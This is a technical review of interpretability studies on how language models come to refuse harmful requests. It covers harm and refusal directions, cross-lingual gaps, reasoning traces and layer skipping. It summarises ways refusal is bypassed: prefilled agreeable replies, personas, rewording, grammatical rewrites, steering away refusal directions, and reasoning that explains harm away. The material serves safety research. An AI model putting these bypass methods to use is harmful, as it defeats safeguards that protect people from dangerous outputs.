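In the first three models, the information in attention's output can cause refusal, and most of its effect passes through later MLPs. But resetting any later MLPs should undo some of the effect, because they all process the altered residual stream. Resetting a random set of later MLP layers blocked 30% to 84% of the shift in refusal evidence, compared with 64% to 87% for the selected layers. The difference was large in Qwen3-8B and small in Gemma. Resetting attention at the same depths blocked at most 19%, which is better evidence that MLPs have a special role than the comparison with random layers.

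Weng and colleagues found a smaller effect in the other direction, when they inserted attention's output for a harmless prompt into the model's run on a harmful one. The number of harmful prompts answered rose from 4 to 22 in Gemma, from 7 to 16 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 10 in Llama. So attention's output on a harmful prompt can help cause a refusal, but most refusals still occur without it.

Two other studies implicate MLPs. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes a chain of components in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Early and middle attention heads respond to harmful input, individual MLP neurons strengthen the signal, and further attention heads produce refusal. Removing the neurons weakened the refusal heads more than removing the earlier heads did. Chu and colleagues identified the earlier heads using pairs of prompts that differ in one word,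 such as "bomb" and "model", so these heads may respond to alarming words more than to harm.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts in six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Swapping late MLP activations changed the models' next-word predictions most, while swapping attention activations mostly had little effect. This is weak evidence about refusal because most of their models were base models and their measure counts any change in the next word, even one unrelated to refusal.

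Two studies found that attention and MLPs both contribute directly to refusal, so attention does more than carry information about harm. Frank attributed about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B to MLPs on varied prompts, but 61% on prompts about a single topic. In OLMo-3-7B, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* put the MLPs' share at 38%. The studies used different measures and prompts, so the exact shares mean little.

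### A harm signal that fades before the output

Probes can detect harm in a prompt many layers before the model's refusal is settled. In the 24-layer GPT-OSS-20B, COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) reports that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the refusal did not settle until around layer 20. Steering was most effective at about layers 12 to 17.

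Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared languages to study what can go wrong in this gap. Their main model, Sarvam-30B, handles English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Like other such models, it answers harmful requests more often in lower-resource languages than in English.

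Kompella and Mahajan translated 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam and computed a harm direction for each language. At layer 11 of 19, the directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with the English direction. The uneven refusals across languages are therefore unlikely to come from a failure to represent harm in the Indian languages.

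The signal was stronger in English than in the other languages. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the others, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. If refusal needs the signal to pass a threshold, the weaker signal in the other languages could explain some of the gap. Kompella and Mahajan acknowledge the difference but place the main failure later in the network.

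One experiment tested whether the harm signal leads directly to refusal. It added the harm direction at layer 10 during one pass through the network and measured how much this raised the log-probability of refusal words at later layers.

| Layer | Change in log-probability of refusal words |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

The effect of adding the harm direction had disappeared by the output. But adding the direction again at every token Sarvam generated made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of equal size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts, so most of the effect is specific to the harm direction.

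Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model builds its refusal over many generated tokens. This fits a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, because an early intervention can change the reasoning, which then affects the answer. It may not apply to models that answer immediately. Kompella and Mahajan's second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does not reason first, so they could not use it to test this part of the account.

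Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern in six Qwen reasoning models. Harm remained readable throughout the reasoning text, but the MLPs added little refusal signal until the answer began. Inserting attention's output from a harmful prompt at that point hardly changed behaviour. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, refusals of harmless prompts went from 7 to 9. This is probably because the finished reasoning already contains the model's assessment of the request, which later layers can still use.

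In Sarvam, the experts associated with harm also differ more between English and the Indian languages in late layers. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten most strongly associated experts at each layer for each language. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at the last layer. The same signal may therefore reach the output through different components in different languages, some of which may have had less safety training. The evidence is only correlational, and Kompella and Mahajan present this explanation as a possible mechanism.

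Attention in Sarvam's last layer pushed against refusal. Halving its contribution made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but changing only the individual heads that seemed responsible had almost no effect. Kompella and Mahajan found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where a late MLP block pushes towards refusal and attention opposes it about as strongly. A model can therefore answer a harmful request either because the push towards refusal is weak or because attention strongly opposes it.

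### What the decision depends on

A refusal might depend on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, or on a broader representation of right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared these possibilities in OLMo-3-7B. It first used short stories, fables and everyday statements to find directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text.

The experiment then used 42 pairs of closely matched requests with opposite moral status, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. It swapped activations between the two requests in a pair at the control token just before the answer, but restricted the swap to a limited number $k$ of moral directions. For a reading $r$, which is either the refusal signal or the signal for moral judgement, the share transferred is

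$$R_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in } r \text{ when swapping only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change in } r \text{ when swapping everything}}.$$

If refusal drew on the same moral content as judgement, the two shares should grow together as $k$ increases.

| Moral directions swapped | Refusal | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

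Swapping only the harm direction transferred 33% of the effect on refusal. The effect on refusal therefore levelled off at about what one harm direction can provide, while additional moral content continued to affect judgement. The same activations contained that content in both cases, so its absence cannot explain why it did not affect refusal.

The shape of the refusal curve is better established than the gap between it and the judgement curve. Refusal levelled off in both the original run and the replication, but the study's test of that gap gave a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment also measured internal signals instead of answers, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test.

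The paper's summary, that refusal reads harm, also somewhat overstates its results. If the harm direction transfers a third of the effect, other differences between the requests must account for much of the rest. By the study's estimate, about three quarters of what affects refusal lies outside the 16 moral directions. Some of this may be harm that a single direction doesn't capture, and some may be unrelated to harm.

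OLMo's pattern did not hold for every model in the study. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while swapping the harm direction alone transferred 59%. Refusal in Llama seems to depend on broad moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between: the moral directions transferred 54% of the effect on refusal and the harm direction 38%, and 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal differed from judgement.

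The study has no interchange result for GPT-OSS-20B. Within the model's reasoning text, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm, well below its cosine with the harm direction, but this is only a correlation. It was easy to change whether the model refused. When the researcher supplied reasoning that presented a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. When the supplied reasoning excused a harmful request, the model answered in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when the test was repeated.

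In Llama, by contrast, refusal seems to be determined early. Removing harmful content reliably weakened the refusal signal at earlier layers but not at layer 16, although adding harmful content at layer 16 did strengthen the signal. An intervention can therefore fail because it is applied at too late a layer, even if it targets information the model used.

### How much post-training adds

Most of the refusal mechanism appears to come from post-training, even though harm can be decoded from the model before then. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* followed OLMo through training and compared the final refusal direction with the direction that separates the same prompts in the base model. The cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice what unrelated directions would produce, so the base model has at most a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The similarity stayed between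 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, with no sign of growth.

The moral directions, by contrast, had nearly settled by the end of pretraining, and the first stage of post-training then rotated them by about 40° without rebuilding them. The comparison may understate how much refusal develops in pretraining, because the study measured refusal at a chat control token that a base model has had little reason to use. But Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs write more refusal after post-training in all 18 pairs also suggests that post-training builds most of the path from harm to refusal.

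However, models may also learn to refuse without explicit examples of refusal. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B base model to follow instructions using data without the usual safety examples. For 62 of 100 harmful commands, the model still gave no harmful answer in any of ten attempts. Some of these answers may have been harmless for other reasons, such as a misunderstanding, but training a model to behave like an assistant may also make it refuse some harmful requests.

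### Features upstream of refusal

If post-training connects refusal to signals that already exist, researchers should be able to find those signals in earlier layers. Daniel and Andy, in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, did this in Gemma-2-2B. They measured refusal as the projection $R$ onto the refusal direction at layer 15 and asked which SAE features at layer 5 would raise it most. For a feature with direction $f_i$, the score is

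$$g_i = f_i \cdot \nabla R,$$

where the gradient $\nabla R$ is the direction of change at layer 5 that increases $R$ fastest. A high score predicts that a little more of the feature will push the model towards refusal.

They applied this to three harmless prompts that the model normally answers. The first was a request for a strategy for hugging someone. Its highest-scoring feature represented sexual content, and adding that feature to the prompt's activations made the model refuse on the grounds that it would not produce sexually explicit material. The second was a question about testing bacteria in a laboratory, and adding a feature for infectious disease led to a refusal that mentioned a dangerous pathogen. The third was a question about getting a client to pay, and adding a feature for scams made the model say it would not help scam people.

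These refusals seem to occur because the model interprets the request differently, since the interventions affected only the prompt and came well before the refusal direction. The evidence is limited to three prompts Daniel and Andy wrote to be borderline and one layer they chose arbitrarily. Still, it suggests that several specific signals, such as those for disease or fraud, can contribute to the same refusal direction.

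The features that lead a model to refuse need not represent danger, and can include a request's grammatical form. Klerings and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. They tested 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted a request as answered if any of ten attempts gave a harmful answer. With the form that worked worst for each model, the share of requests answered was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than with commands. Larger models were not consistently better.

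The harm signal changed much less. Klerings and colleagues trained probes on commands and applied them to the other forms, where accuracy stayed at around 70%. The probes could therefore still detect harm when the grammar changed, although 70% is not very good when chance is 50%. The signal could also be weaker in some forms even if accuracy is stable.

Klerings and colleagues then looked for a cause in Gemma-2-2B with Daniel and Andy's method, keeping only features that respond to grammatical form. One feature at layer 5 was active on commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused all 97 of the reworded harmful prompts it had previously answered. Three random features at the same strength caused refusal in 18% of cases on average. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of harmless prompts on similar subjects, but a separate test showed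 no sign that commands alone cause refusals of everyday requests.

Klerings and colleagues describe this as a soft AND-gate, in which the model refuses when a request is both harmful and phrased as a command. A sum with a threshold would behave similarly. Suppose harm adds 2 to the refusal signal, a command adds 1, and the model refuses above 2.5. The model then refuses a harmful command (3) but answers a harmful question (2) and a harmless command (1). It would also refuse a request harmful enough to add 3, however it was phrased.

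The sum fits the results better than a strict AND. Gemma-2-2B refused 76 to 98 of the 100 harmful prompts in each of the other forms, so a prompt does not have to be a command to be refused. Suppressing the command feature also produced harmful answers to only 8% of the commands that the model had refused. Klerings and colleagues therefore overstate the role of grammatical form when they describe it as necessary for refusal. The form contributes to refusal, and matters most when the harm signal is too weak to cause refusal alone.

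This dependence probably comes from the training data. Among the commands and questions in three open post-training datasets, commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts at each stage. Klerings and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with safety examples phrased as commands and one with examples in varied forms. The first version answered 85% of harmful requests in the form it handled worst, while the second answered 8% of requests in that form. For commands, however, the share answered rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because the second version had seen fewer harmful commands. Both training runs were small, so these results are better evidence about the cause than about how to train a safe model.

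### Whether "gate" is the right word

Frank uses "gate" for an early component that influences whether later ones start to push towards refusal, though it need not determine the answer. The conference abstract of *How Alignment Routes* makes a stronger claim, that a model's ability to give harmful help is "gated by routing, not removed". This reasonably describes the whole path from recognition to refusal, but it is misleading if readers think a single head does the gating.

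The best evidence for a single gate head comes from Phi. Frank wrote harmful requests in a code that stopped the model from refusing, then inserted the gate head's activation from the plain version of each request. By an automated count, refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120. Inserting the gate head, or even ten heads, produced no refusals in Qwen, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 plain prompts. Phi's gate head can trigger a refusal under some conditions, but Phi also refuses almost as often without it.

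COAI Research found a group of features in GPT-OSS-20B that are active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusals, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect. Refusal therefore needs these features, but it also depends on other conditions.

No component in these studies is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and many components contribute to it. In OLMo, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* credited the strongest head with 11.7% of attention's contribution to the refusal signal, the top ten with 45%, and the top 67 with 80%.

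The term "gate" describes the combined refusal signal better than it describes any of the components that produce it. Many heads and MLPs add to this signal, some subtract from it, and the model refuses when the total is high enough. Removing one direction at every layer can nearly eliminate refusal when removing one head does not, because removing the direction removes the total regardless of which components produced it.

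Even this combined signal does not always fix the outcome before the answer begins. In Sarvam, a push towards refusal had to continue as the model generated text, and in GPT-OSS, new reasoning could reverse the result. A reading at the end of the prompt may therefore be too early to show whether a reasoning model will refuse.

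## When recognised harm does not stop the answer

A strong harm signal does not guarantee a refusal. Of the 200 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth*, 62 received a harmful answer even though a probe had classified them as dangerous at layer 20. At least three explanations are possible. The signal may be as strong as usual but outweighed by something else that favours answering. It may come too late, or last too briefly, to affect the reply. Or the model's reasoning may change its representation of the request from harmful to acceptable.

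A simple model helps to separate these. Let $H$ be the harm signal's push towards refusal when the language model settles on a reply, and let $C$ be the push towards answering. The language model refuses if $H > C$. Suppose an ordinary harmful request gives $H = 3$ and $C = 1$, so the model refuses it.

| Explanation | $H$ and $C$ when the reply is settled | Harm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Overpowered | 3 and 5 | high throughout |
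| Too late or too brief | 0 and 1 | high, but only at other times |
| Revised | 0.5 and 1 | high at first, then lowered by the model's reasoning |

Adding enough harm signal at the right moment would restore refusal in all three cases. An experiment that restores refusal therefore can't identify the explanation unless it also shows when the signal matters or how strong it was beforehand.

### Attacks that leave the prompt alone

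Kwon studied an attack that leaves the user's prompt unchanged and begins the model's reply as if the model had agreed. The model then continues from that opening. The table shows how often four small models refused harmful AdvBench prompts, and the average score a harm probe gave to the prompts they answered under attack.

| Model | Refused, no attack | Refused, under attack | Harm score of answered prompts |
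|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

For comparison, harmless prompts had an average score of 0.055 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack was somewhat less effective on larger models, with Qwen2.5-7B still refusing 24% of the prompts and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refusing 15%. Kwon counted refusals by stock phrases, but most of the replies not counted as refusals did comply. In a sample of 50 attacked replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those contained coherent harmful material.

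The probe measures the harm signal at the last token of the prompt. Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing in the reply can change that activation. The reading is therefore the same with and without the attack, as it would be under any other attack that alters only the reply, and the match is not evidence that the signal is robust.

The scores show that the model strongly represented harm in the prompts it went on to answer, so weak recognition does not explain the failure, which occurred in the reply. They do not cover attacks that reword the prompt, which can weaken that representation, or measure whether the model still represents the harm once it has started to answer. The scores are high partly because the probe was trained on AdvBench prompts, although Kwon's separate test of harm and wording makes it unlikely that alarming words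 are responsible.

The harm signal also seems to keep some influence under attack. The full-strength attack left too few refusals to compare, so Kwon used a weaker version, under which the model still refused 41 of 70 prompts. The harm score predicted which prompts the model would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer, while prompt length and the number of alarming words did no better than chance. This is what one would expect if the full-strength attack overpowers the harm signal, because the signal's strength should matter most when the signal and the attack are nearly balanced. But 70 prompts is a small sample, and picking the best layer biases the 0.72 upward.

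### Restoring the signal in the reply

Kwon next added the harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations during the attacked reply. With the direction added at layer 12, the model refused 48% of 100 harmful prompts. Random directions of the same length, at right angles to the harm direction, produced 14% refusals on average, and the 95% interval for the difference was 22 to 46 percentage points. On harmless prompts, the refusal rates were 12% with the harm direction and 3% with the random directions. In a further test that used separate prompts to compute and test the direction, the rates on harmful prompts were 42% and 13%.

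The harm direction therefore influences refusal in this setting. Individual random directions restored between 0% and 60% of refusals, so a single random direction would have been a poor control.

A more drastic version of the experiment failed its control. Kwon replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average activation for harmful prompts, and the model refused in every case. It also refused in every case when the replacement was the average activation for harmless prompts, so disrupting the forced opening was evidently enough to restore refusal.

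The timing of the intervention mattered a great deal. Kwon varied it across the forced opening and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| A single token at the start of the reply | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window, at half strength | 0% |

A harm signal that arrives in the second half of this window therefore has almost no effect, even at twice the strength. This is the best causal evidence that recognition can come too late. However, the window is short, so "late" means only a dozen or so tokens into the answer. The first half also includes the words the attacker supplied. When Kwon added the direction only to the tokens the model generated itself, this restored at most 3% of refusals.

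A broader intervention did work on the generated tokens. Kwon averaged the model's activations over the first few generated tokens when it refused without the attack and when it complied under the attack, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations during new attacked replies. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from about 0% to 74%, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same length. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 12% to 18%. Phi-3-mini gave similar results for harmful prompts (69%, against 2% for the control). The difference between refusing and complying includes more than the representation of harm, which fits the evidence that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate signals.

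### What overpowers the signal

The opposing push could come from a mechanism specific to safety, such as a component that suppresses the harm signal when a reply sounds agreeable, or from ordinary text prediction, since a reply that begins by agreeing usually goes on to help. To distinguish between these, Kwon blocked attention from the early generated tokens to the forced opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked. Blocking attention later in the reply had almost no effect.

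The same test is more informative on the base version of the model, which has no safety training to suppress. Blocking attention to the opening cut the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking attention cut the share from 68% to 30%. Most of the opening's effect therefore comes from ordinary prediction.

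Safety training still affects what a model does when blocking attention makes compliance less likely. The chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon describes this as a fallback, in which the chat model tends to refuse once the opening loses its influence, while the base model's text gets worse. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention still reduced harmful content but did not clearly bring back refusals.

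These experiments support two of the explanations. The agreeable opening overpowers the harm signal, and each further token of compliance adds to the text the model is continuing, so a later harm signal has more to overcome. Blocking direct attention to the opening still left about three quarters of the harmful prompts without a refusal, so that attention is only one of the ways the opening affects the answer. Some of the opening's influence is already in the activations by the time the first new token appears, and this test could not remove it.

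### Layers that run after recognition

What happens in later layers can also stop a harm signal from reaching the reply. *SafeDepth* studied language models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of them, FlexiDepth, is a modified Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the prompts in a WildJailbreak test, compared with 8.3% for the unmodified model.

The skipped layers mattered mainly while the model was reading the prompt. Running all of them only at that stage cut harmful answers to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when they ran only while the model was writing its answer. However, running them only during reading also raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 12% to 27.6%. Running every layer at both stages reduced harmful answers to 7.6% and refusals of safe prompts to 7.2%.

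The effect depended on which layer was restored, not on the amount of computation. A separate test restored one layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 reduced harmful answers from 50% to 21.9%, but restoring layer 32 had no effect.

*SafeDepth* then tested the effect of skipping a single layer in individual cases where a probe at layer 16 had already given a strong harm reading. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when layer 21 ran, but wrote it when that layer was skipped. In another, it refused to write an exposé based on unverified claims when layer 20 ran, but agreed when that layer was skipped. Skipping a later layer could not change the layer-16 reading, just as the reply could not change Kwon's prompt reading. The outcome still changed in both cases, even though everything up to layer 16 was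 the same.

Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for 6 combinations of prompt and layer, and left the refusal in place for 170. Running a missing layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. *SafeDepth* takes the 170 unchanged refusals as a sign that the intervention is selective, but they also show that refusal usually survives the loss of a layer. These results don't show that a single missing layer explains most of the 62 harmful answers.

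These cases are consistent with the signal being present too briefly, or with the components that should act on it not running. They are weaker evidence about ordinary chat models, which always run every layer. An ordinary model could fail similarly only if a later layer ran but did not pass on what earlier layers had detected.

### Recognition while the answer is being written

A model that has started answering a harmful request could still stop if it represents the harm during its reply. *HARC* looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B by applying its two pairs of harm and refusal directions, one for the prompt and one for the reply, to successful attacks. These attacks gave the model a persona, rewrote the request, or hid the request in code.

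| Attack | Harm at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Both signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | active | suppressed | strong |
| Rewritten request | suppressed | active | strong |
| Request hidden in code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

The harm signal was therefore present during the reply in all three cases, including two where it was missing at the prompt. *HARC* concludes that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change its reply. The paper found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B.

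Lateness cannot fully explain the results for the rewritten requests, because the refusal signal was active before the reply began and the model still answered. *HARC* took these readings at layer 27 of 32, where the refusal direction may have less control over the output than in the middle of the network.

The meaning of a harm reading in the reply is also in some doubt, because *HARC*'s harm direction for the reply separates harmful text from harmless text, so a model that is writing harmful text should score high almost automatically. *HARC* also reports each attack's reading at the token where it peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they are on average.

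Kwon's measurements show that the harm reading at a given position can depend strongly on the words there. At the start of the reply, the reading was 2.80 without an attack and 0.22 with one, but forcing the reply to begin with an unrelated harmless phrase lowered it further, to −0.82. A reading in the reply therefore partly reflects the text at that point, and a rise in it does not prove that the model's original assessment of the request has persisted.

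Yin, Han and Li compared harmful requests with reworded versions that got past the model's refusal, using 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. They measured the activity of middle-layer attention heads along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. With the reworded requests, average activity was 56% of its level with the originals in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. The signal persists, as they emphasise, but it is clearly weaker. Attacks that reword the prompt may therefore succeed partly by reducing the signal and partly by overpowering what remains.

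### Where reasoning models decide

When a chat model answers immediately, the decision to refuse has to form around the first few tokens of its reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so the decision could form before that text, during it, or at the transition to the answer.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five reasoning texts and then five answers from each text. They scored every answer between 0 for a refusal and 1 for full compliance, and compared two standard deviations:

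$$\sigma(\text{all answers to a prompt}) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(\text{answers that share a reasoning text}).$$

Suppose one reasoning text always leads to refusal and another to compliance. The spread across all answers is then 0.5, but the spread among answers that share a text is 0. In all four models, fixing the text substantially reduced the spread. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell to 0.003, although that model refused so consistently that its answers varied little to begin with.

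This is good causal evidence because every run on a prompt starts from the same activations, so any difference between the outcomes must come from the tokens the model samples. But it only applies to prompts with varying outcomes. If a model refuses a prompt every time, the test cannot show whether the refusal was determined before the reasoning or by the reasoning in each run.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected, for each model, 32 prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning text. They cut each text off after each sentence in turn and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating texts from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was settled more gradually.

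Small differences in the first sentence could determine whether a model complied. For a request about identity theft, all 15 continuations ended in refusal when the first sentence was a comment that someone was asking how to do it. When the first sentence was instead about working out how someone might do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. The same two openings gave scores of 0.13 and 1.00 in a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's texts. However, a third opening that also took up the task scored only 0.18 in the first model, so whether the text starts by commenting on the request does not fully explain the difference.

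Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't guide its answer. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. The two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the activation at the first reasoning token strongly predicts whether the model will refuse, and that the apparent deliberation that follows has only limited influence on the answer.

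The two results can both be true. If a model always refuses 45 out of 100 prompts, always answers another 45, and its response to the other 10 depends on the text it happens to write, a reading at the first token could get the 90 consistent prompts right and half of the others by luck, for an accuracy of 95%. The text would still fully determine the outcome for the other 10, which are the kind of prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected. An early decision also fits their finding that one sentence was often enough in the Llama model.

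Steering experiments show that the text can keep a model's decision from changing. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusing.

| Reasoning text | Refusals reversed by steering |
|---|---|
| Original text kept | 39% |
| Text removed | 70% |
| Text rewritten by the model under steering | 94% |

The original reasoning supported refusal, so it counteracted the change in activations. When the model rewrote the reasoning under steering, the new text supported compliance and preserved 48% of the effect after the researchers turned the steering off. As in Kwon's finding for replies, text that points towards an outcome becomes a cause of that outcome once the model has written it. This may also explain why Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction was less reliable in reasoning models than in ordinary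 chat models. Removal also reduced performance on reasoning benchmarks, typically by 5% to 30%.

### Reasoning that lowers the harm reading

In the cases so far, either the harm signal was strong but failed to control the answer, or an attack had weakened it. A reasoning model can also weaken its own harm signal without any attack. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studies this in models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Its main example, s1.1-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, none intended to weaken its safety.

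On 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the original chat models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. In roughly 20% to 60% of these failures, the reasoning included at least one sentence that explained away the harm. For example, a model assumed that someone asking how to steal customers' card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences. When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether the prompts were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe, so the training had not erased their ability to recognise harm.

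Yong and Bach tracked that recognition through the reasoning using two directions computed in the original Qwen model. One separates answers that call a request unsafe from answers that call it safe, which they use to measure perceived harmfulness. The other separates compliance from refusal. They then measured how each sentence of s1.1-7B's reasoning changed the readings on both directions. In one case, the model wrote early on that the request was illegal. It then suggested that the user might be curious, writing a story, or studying extremism. Across these sentences, perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose, and the model ended by giving the harmful instructions.

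A falling reading could reflect only how far the model has got in its reasoning. Yong and Bach tested this on 102 cases they had labelled by hand. They stopped the model at a sentence that explained the harm away and had it rewrite the sentence until a second model no longer classified it that way. The preceding text was the same for both versions, so any difference in how the reading changed must come from the sentence itself.

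| Sentence | Change in perceived harmfulness | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the harm away | −2.9 ± 0.4 | +3.1 ± 0.8 |
| Rewritten so that it does not | +0.1 ± 0.5 | −0.2 ± 0.7 |

This comparison shows that the excuses lower the harm reading, but not that the lower reading causes the harmful answer, because it measured activations rather than final answers. Letting the model finish its reasoning from both versions of the sentence and counting refusals would test whether the excuses also change the final answer.

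Yong and Bach provide some evidence for the second link. They added the perceived-harmfulness direction immediately after an excuse, and refusals became more frequent as they increased its strength. In the extremism example, the model returned to the legal risks and declined. Harm readings therefore still affect the answer at this stage. But adding harm signal can also restore refusal when the original signal was outweighed rather than revised, so the experiment doesn't show that revision was the main cause.

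The compliance reading of s1.1-7B was already strongly positive at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, while the original Qwen model's was strongly negative. In terms of the simple model, training had raised $C$ before the reasoning began to lower $H$. Both changes probably matter. When Yong and Bach retrained the model with some examples of reasoning about safety, it became less compliant and refused most harmful requests, yet about 37% of its safe answers followed reasoning that contained an excuse. Explaining the harm away is evidently not enough to produce a harmful answer when the push towards compliance is weaker.

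### Harm acknowledged and answered anyway

Reasoning texts also suggest that in many failures the model does not revise its judgement that the request is harmful. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, examined the reasoning behind harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts. In nearly 80% of these answers, the model had identified the risk in its reasoning and then overridden that judgement. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 93.7%.

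Mao and colleagues sorted these overrides into types in five models. In 37% to 41% of them, the model reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example as educational. In another 57% to 59%, it still judged the request risky but treated a warning as a sufficient response. The rest involved faulty logic. Only the reinterpretations are revisions in the sense used here. In DeepSeek-R1 they account for about 38% of all harmful answers (41% of 93.7%), which is within the range that Yong and Bach found for excuses. The warnings look more like an overpowered signal, since the model still describes the request as dangerous while it helps.

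This evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determines its answer. A model could write a warning because its training data often put warnings next to such material, even if its internal harm signal had already faded. Checking for that signal requires measuring the model's activations.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 15.4% to 22.9% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable in the activations in both modes, but refusal and compliance were separable only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, refusal and compliance overlapped throughout the reasoning text.

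So harm remained readable while the signal for how to respond to it became unclear, which counts against revision as the usual cause. However, Yan and colleagues averaged their readings over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a clear decision at one of them. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so the harm reading may partly reflect differences in style.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at each token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In reasoning models with poor safety records, the predicted refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that mark its end. Models with better records showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that lowered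 the score, and weakening 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

They interpret this as the model intending to refuse and suppressing that intention at the last moment, which would be a clear case of an overpowered signal. But the probe could have learned to detect harm as well as refusal, because its examples of refusal were responses to harmful AdvBench prompts and its other examples were ordinary conversations. The high score during the reasoning might then mean only that the text discusses something harmful, and the model may never have been about to refuse. In that case, the score would drop at the first point where the activations reflect the decision. Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation in prompts, where harm and refusal are readable at different tokens.

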